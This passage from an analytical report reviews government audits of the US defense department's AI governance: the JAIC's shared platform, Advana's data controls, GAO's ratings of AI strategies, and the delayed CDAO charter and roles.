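The disagreement over legal and privacy standards was easier to resolve. The auditors wanted standards for determining who was legally responsible in cases the department might face, such as a self-driving vehicle misidentifying an object and killing someone. They also wanted guidance on collecting personal data and obtaining consent to use it. Some components had made their own arrangements. For example, a Marine Corps analyst removed names and birthdays from large datasets before the data entered a contractor-led research environment.

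The CIO replied that no single standard could fit every case and proposed standard operating procedures written with legal counsel. The auditors accepted this and asked for a signed copy. Procedures are probably the better tool because they can require a lawyer's review without fixing the result in advance. However, they depend more on the people applying them. The recommendation was open in March 2021 and absent from the October 2025 list, so the auditors apparently closed it in between.

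### The rise and end of the Joint Common Foundation

In March 2020 the auditors found that the JAIC had taken no steps towards the shared repository of data and tools that the 2018 strategy required, and had no timeline for creating it. Officials in the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Strategic Capabilities Office said they would benefit from the repository. With it, developers could get data faster, and the department would pay for the same tools less often.

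The CIO answered that the JAIC had designed the Joint Common Foundation for this purpose. It would hold source code, models and algorithms, operate at several classification levels, and give developers access to cloud services, high-performance computers and test ranges. The auditors said they would close the recommendation once the platform existed and the JAIC had told components how it would keep the repository up to date.

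Two years later, in March 2022, GAO found that the Joint Common Foundation still needed a plan. It recommended a roadmap with all the requirements and milestones for developing the platform and bringing users onto it. The department agreed, but in January 2023 officials told GAO that they had merged key areas of the platform into the Advana analytics system, and provided a roadmap for AI development tools there. In a September 2025 memorandum, the CDAO confirmed that the department had discontinued support for the Joint Common Foundation. It added that users and programs across the department had tested and adopted alternatives meant to meet the same needs.

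GAO closed its recommendation as implemented, which was reasonable if the purpose was to make the department plan its shared AI tools, since a roadmap existed. The closure does not show that the original platform succeeded. GAO relied on the CDAO's memorandum for the claim that people were using the alternatives, and did not say how many were. The Inspector General's recommendation for a repository was also off the list of open recommendations by October 2025, but it is unclear whether the auditors closed it because of the Joint Common Foundation, its replacements or something else.

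### Advana's own controls

Advana also had problems by the time the Joint Common Foundation ended. Defense One (2025) reports that Advana had more than 72,000 users by 2023, and that its unexpected growth strained the system so much that the CDAO paused development in June 2024. In January 2026 the department ordered Advana split into three programs. One, the War Data Platform, is to provide standardised access to data for AI agents and other applications, according to the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026). DefenseScoop reported that the financial part was to return to the comptroller's office.

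The Inspector General's office, now also using the name DoW OIG, published an audit of the system four months later. DoW OIG's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) examined the connections through which Advana receives data from 387 non-financial systems. The auditors found that:

- 78 of the systems (20 percent) had no data sharing agreement setting out who was responsible for what;
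- 26 of the 29 users with privileged access had inaccurate or incomplete request forms, including 14 contractors whose forms showed expired access dates;
- Advana had no general checks on whether incoming data were complete and valid;
- the CDAO's office did not automatically tell the owners of source systems when a transfer failed.

The figure for agreements is stronger evidence than anything in the 2020 sample, because the auditors checked every system in scope. They also rated 15 of the 20 controls they tested as effective, but ten of those 15 only required the CDAO's office to have policies and procedures. The auditors showed that errors in Advana could go unnoticed, but they did not check the data's accuracy and so did not establish that it contained many errors.

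Officials in the CDAO's office said they had not thought the NIST requirements applied to every source system, and blamed high staff turnover for some of the gaps. In its formal reply, the office said it wanted fewer data sharing agreements, to move closer to a policy of "any authorized user for any authorized purpose". It also said the access forms were four years old and that a new, automated process had replaced them. It considered the owners of the source systems responsible for checking the data.

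Sharing data widely is in tension with controlling it, and individual agreements with hundreds of systems take time. But the office also rejected a banner warning users that data might be inaccurate or incomplete. The banner would not have restricted access, and the office acknowledged that the source systems contained such data. The auditors left 10 of their 12 recommendations unresolved, including five that the office had said it agreed with, and asked for further comments by 8 June 2026.

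## Did the department have a complete strategy and a clear division of responsibility?

The department had an AI strategy from 2018, but GAO found in 2022 that neither it nor nine related documents fully covered resources or risks. The department issued new strategies in 2023 and 2026. It took longer to settle who was responsible for what. The JAIC's director missed a March 2020 deadline for doing so, and the department had still not published the full policy in August 2025.

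### Why the governance framework was late

The Deputy Secretary designated the JAIC's director as the senior official for AI on 2 October 2019, seven weeks after the deadline in section 238 and 15 months after the JAIC began. The designation memorandum gave the director until 30 March 2020 to present a formal AI policy, a division of roles and responsibilities, and a governance structure. JAIC officials told DoD OIG that they would miss that date.

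They explained that, without the designation, the JAIC had no authority to coordinate AI work across the department. It had therefore given priority to hiring permanent staff, because people on loan kept leaving, and to setting up its mission initiatives. It had also worked on ethical principles, which the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee, proposed in October 2019 and the department adopted in February 2020.

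The explanation is only partly convincing. The Deputy Secretary had separately told the JAIC to develop a governance framework, and the DoD CIO said in May 2019 that the JAIC would do so. The JAIC needed authority to make the services follow rules, but it could have drafted the rules without that authority. Still, the leadership was responsible for the late designation, which left the director less than six months to produce all three items.

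The CIO replied that the audit did not fully reflect the JAIC's work over the past year. He said the JAIC had given the Deputy Secretary an implementation plan that provided for the AI Executive Steering Group, a working group and nine subcommittees on subjects such as the workforce, testing and responsible AI. The auditors answered that they had acknowledged some progress, including the ethical principles, but the framework still needed the elements they had identified.

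Both sides were partly right. GAO later listed version 1.0 of an AI governance plan, dated May 2020, which was after the deadline and after the auditors had finished their fieldwork, but a month before they published. The department had also created committees, but getting them to work was harder, and in September 2021 it was still revising the steering group's charter.

The audit's last recommendation to the JAIC was for a strategy to identify similar AI projects and promote collaboration on them. The auditors gave suicide prevention as an example. The Marine Corps was developing technology to identify marines at risk, and one of its analysts said the Army was using data analytics for the same purpose. A joint tool might have worked for all the services.

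The CIO agreed to the recommendation. He said extra staff in fiscal 2021, early contact with users, the new committees and twice-yearly project reviews would help. The auditors considered the recommendation resolved but wanted to see the strategy itself, and they still listed it as open in March 2021. In July 2021, officials told GAO that they had "closed or resolved" the audit's governance recommendations, which may mean merely that the two sides had agreed on a remedy. The recommendation was no longer listed as open by October 2025.

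### Ten tests for a strategy

GAO's March 2022 assessment used ten characteristics of a comprehensive strategy. Seven came from its earlier work on strategic planning, and three (ethical values, workforce and risk) came from federal standards for internal control. Two analysts rated each document, and a third settled the results without knowing which analyst had given which rating.

GAO rated the 2018 AI strategy together with its public summary. It then rated nine associated documents:

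- four department-wide ones: the AI governance plan, the Digital Modernization Strategy, the Data Strategy and the AI Education Strategy;
- five from the services: one each from the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps, and two from the Navy.

| Characteristic | 2018 AI strategy | Other nine: full | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and objectives | Full | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Mission statement | Full | 8 | 0 | 1 |
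| Workforce | Full | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Roles, responsibilities and coordination | Partial | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Ethical values | Full | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Problem, scope and methodology | Partial | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Activities, milestones and performance measures | Partial | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Resources and investments | Partial | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Risk | Partial | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| External factors | Partial | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The documents covered the department's goals and people well, but were weak on costs and possible obstacles to those goals. The 2018 strategy listed AI risks without explaining how to reduce or respond to them. It discussed resources only in general terms, and adversaries' progress was the only external factor it covered.

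Officials gave GAO various reasons for the gaps. A JAIC official said the department had not determined the resources when it issued the 2018 strategy. An Army official said performance measures usually go in the order that carries out a strategy rather than in the strategy itself. A Navy official said the service had too few AI systems in use to have data on risk.

The Army's reason is fair, because GAO rated documents and a service could score badly for putting its targets elsewhere. The Navy's reason is weaker, because GAO was asking about risks to the strategy's objectives, and planners can identify many of those risks before any system is in use. The Navy official also said that some actions in the Navy's annex were proposals that nobody had carried out, which milestones would have made easier to see.

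GAO attributed the gaps to a lack of instructions. In September 2018, the Deputy Secretary ordered the military departments and other organisations to write annexes to the AI strategy but did not specify what they should contain. The Air Force annex had no section on methodology because it copied the general structure of the 2018 strategy, which had none.

The department also had no procedure for reviewing these documents. The Army planned no revision, the Marine Corps was writing a roadmap to update its annex, and the Space Force had not decided whether to have a strategy. The law behind the AI strategy did not require reviews, but the strategy was an annex to the National Defense Strategy, which the department must update at least every four years and assess in the years between.

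GAO recommended guidance that would require future strategies to include all ten characteristics. It also asked the department to consider GAO's AI accountability framework, published in June 2021 for people who manage or audit government AI. The framework's four principles are governance, data, performance and monitoring, each with recommended practices, questions to ask about them, and procedures for auditors. GAO developed it from a forum of government and outside experts, interviews and a literature review. GAO did not rate the department against the framework because the department's strategies predated it, but several of the governance practices match the ten characteristics.

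### Cooperation without clear roles

GAO also compared the department's cooperation on AI with seven leading practices, and judged that it had partially adopted every one. Since the ratings are identical, the details are more informative:

| Practice | In place | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes and accountability | Work on internal measures at the JAIC | Performance measures and milestones |
| Bridging organisational cultures | Work on a shared platform | Agreed terms |
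| Leadership | JAIC director reporting to the Deputy Secretary | Defined leadership roles in the governance structure |
| Roles and responsibilities | Steering group, working group and nine subcommittees | A defined role for the JAIC among them |
| Participants | A list of organisations working on AI | A rule on who had to work with the JAIC |
| Resources | A growing JAIC budget | Enough experts, according to the survey |
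| Written guidance | The 2018 memorandum on projects above $15 million | Detailed requirements for collaboration |

The committees the CIO had cited in 2020 were therefore part of the problem GAO described. The JAIC's director co-chaired the steering group, but the group did not belong to the JAIC. A senior JAIC official said the structure might not be the best tool for collaboration because it did not ensure that anyone worked with the JAIC. An official from the under secretary's office for intelligence and security said the subcommittees were poorly attended and tended to discuss basic issues.

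GAO's survey suggested that much of the cooperation depended on personal contacts. Ninety-four percent of respondents said they used informal discussions with at least one partner organisation. They reported some form of written agreement in only 23 percent of their working relationships, and working groups or similar bodies in 64 percent. The first figure is a share of respondents and the other two are shares of relationships, so they are not directly comparable.

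One official called informal networking the most effective way to collaborate, although another respondent said individual personalities made it difficult. Respondents from 20 of the 39 organisations said a lack of clearly defined roles was an obstacle. All four intelligence organisations that responded mentioned classification problems or data-sharing policies.

In October 2021, officials told GAO they expected to finish drafting an AI directive within 90 days. They had no date for issuing it and gave no details of its contents. GAO's seventh recommendation was to finalise and issue guidance and agreements defining the roles of the services and other components.

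### What GAO accepted

The department agreed to all seven recommendations, and GAO has closed six as implemented. Three of the six concerned the inventory, the shared platform and common terms. GAO closed the other three, on strategy, periodic review and performance measures, based on the *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* of November 2023, which replaced the 2018 strategy, and the implementation guidance that the CDAO shared in March 2024.

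GAO accepted that the 2023 strategy included the four principles of GAO's accountability framework, which it said "overlap" with the ten characteristics. This was a looser test than the one GAO used in 2022. GAO's explanation does not mention resources or external factors, two of the three weakest areas, and gives no new ratings.

GAO had asked for periodic reviews of both the department's strategy and the services' annexes. It accepted a process in the 2024 guidance for deciding each year whether the strategy needed updating, but its explanation for doing so covers only the department's strategy.

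GAO had asked for guidance that included key performance indicators for AI. The 2023 strategy set out outcomes and promised indicators later, and the 2024 guidance described a process for developing and assessing them. GAO decided that this met the intent of its recommendation, although the department had shown only how it would produce the indicators, not what they were. The JAIC had expected to report quantitative results by December 2021.

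### The missing charter

The change of organisations complicated work on the seventh recommendation. When the CDAO's office opened on 1 February 2022, the Deputy Secretary ordered a charter for it by 1 June. The DoD Inspector General's November 2024 evaluation of the CDAO's work on AI strategy and policy found that the charter and the instruction meant to put it into practice were still drafts in June 2024, two years after the charter was due. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed across the department and a shortage of staff in the office that publishes its policies.

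The evaluators found more than 60 directives, memorandums and other documents that still named one of the four merged organisations, including the JAIC, as their owner. The draft charter and instruction would have cancelled or absorbed only six of them.

One effect of the delay was that the CDAO and the CIO disagreed about what "infrastructure" covered, especially for cloud systems that include AI. The Deputy Secretary had made the CDAO responsible for "enabling digital infrastructure", while the CIO was responsible for information systems generally, and both offices worried that their responsibilities overlapped. During the evaluation they began working together on a database to account for AI spending, and the CIO handed over two data-sharing policies that both offices thought belonged with the CDAO.

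The DoD Inspector General recommended that the CDAO publish an implementation plan for the 2023 strategy, review the old documents, and get the charter and instruction approved. The CDAO's office neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, but it objected to the finding that it might be unable to manage the strategy without an approved plan. It said that it was already following written guidance and that the signed strategy gave it all the authority it needed. The office wrote that it had sent out this guidance in March 2023, but it must have meant 2024, because the strategy did not exist until November 2023.

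The objection had some merit, because a working group was already using the guidance and representatives of 44 organisations had attended the group's meetings in March and May 2024. The evaluators closed that recommendation after receiving the final version.

They rejected another of the office's suggestions, to blame uneven use of AI on the department's "organizationally siloed structure", saying they had no evidence for it. They also had good reason to be cautious in their own warning that the department "may not" be getting the full benefits of AI, since they had studied policies and interviewed officials but had not measured how well any AI system performed.

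### A charter, then another move

The department issued the charter in November 2024, the month the evaluation came out. According to GAO, a "Capstone Directive" was to follow and define the components' roles in AI collaboration, which was what GAO had asked for. The department had not published that directive by August 2025.

That month, the department moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, so the CDAO no longer reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. The department also ordered the under secretary's office to update the nine-month-old charter. In April 2026, GAO's page still listed the seventh recommendation as open and showed no developments after the move.

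The department issued another strategy, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, in January 2026. According to a GAO report published on 14 October 2026, the strategy calls for an "AI first" fighting force, sets new timelines for AI development, and requires metrics showing how new AI capabilities affect missions. Timelines and metrics were among the weak points of the earlier documents. The strategy also redefines Responsible AI, the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, to include using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

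GAO's October report shows that responsibilities are clearer than in 2022, at least on paper. The charter gives the CDAO the main responsibility for overseeing AI policy. An earlier plan, from June 2022, divides Responsible AI into 64 lines of effort and assigns them to particular organisations. Under that plan, the CDAO provides guidance and the components do most of the work.

Cooperation was still a weakness, however. The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes GAO's report. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. Officials from four components told GAO that they had problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had difficulty learning about other components'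 practices while it was building its own governance structure. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026.

GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule, and address the staffing needs. Bot Mutiny reports that the department agreed to both. GAO also recommended that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on similar AI issues. The seventh recommendation is an obvious candidate for such an order, unless the department has acted on it since April.
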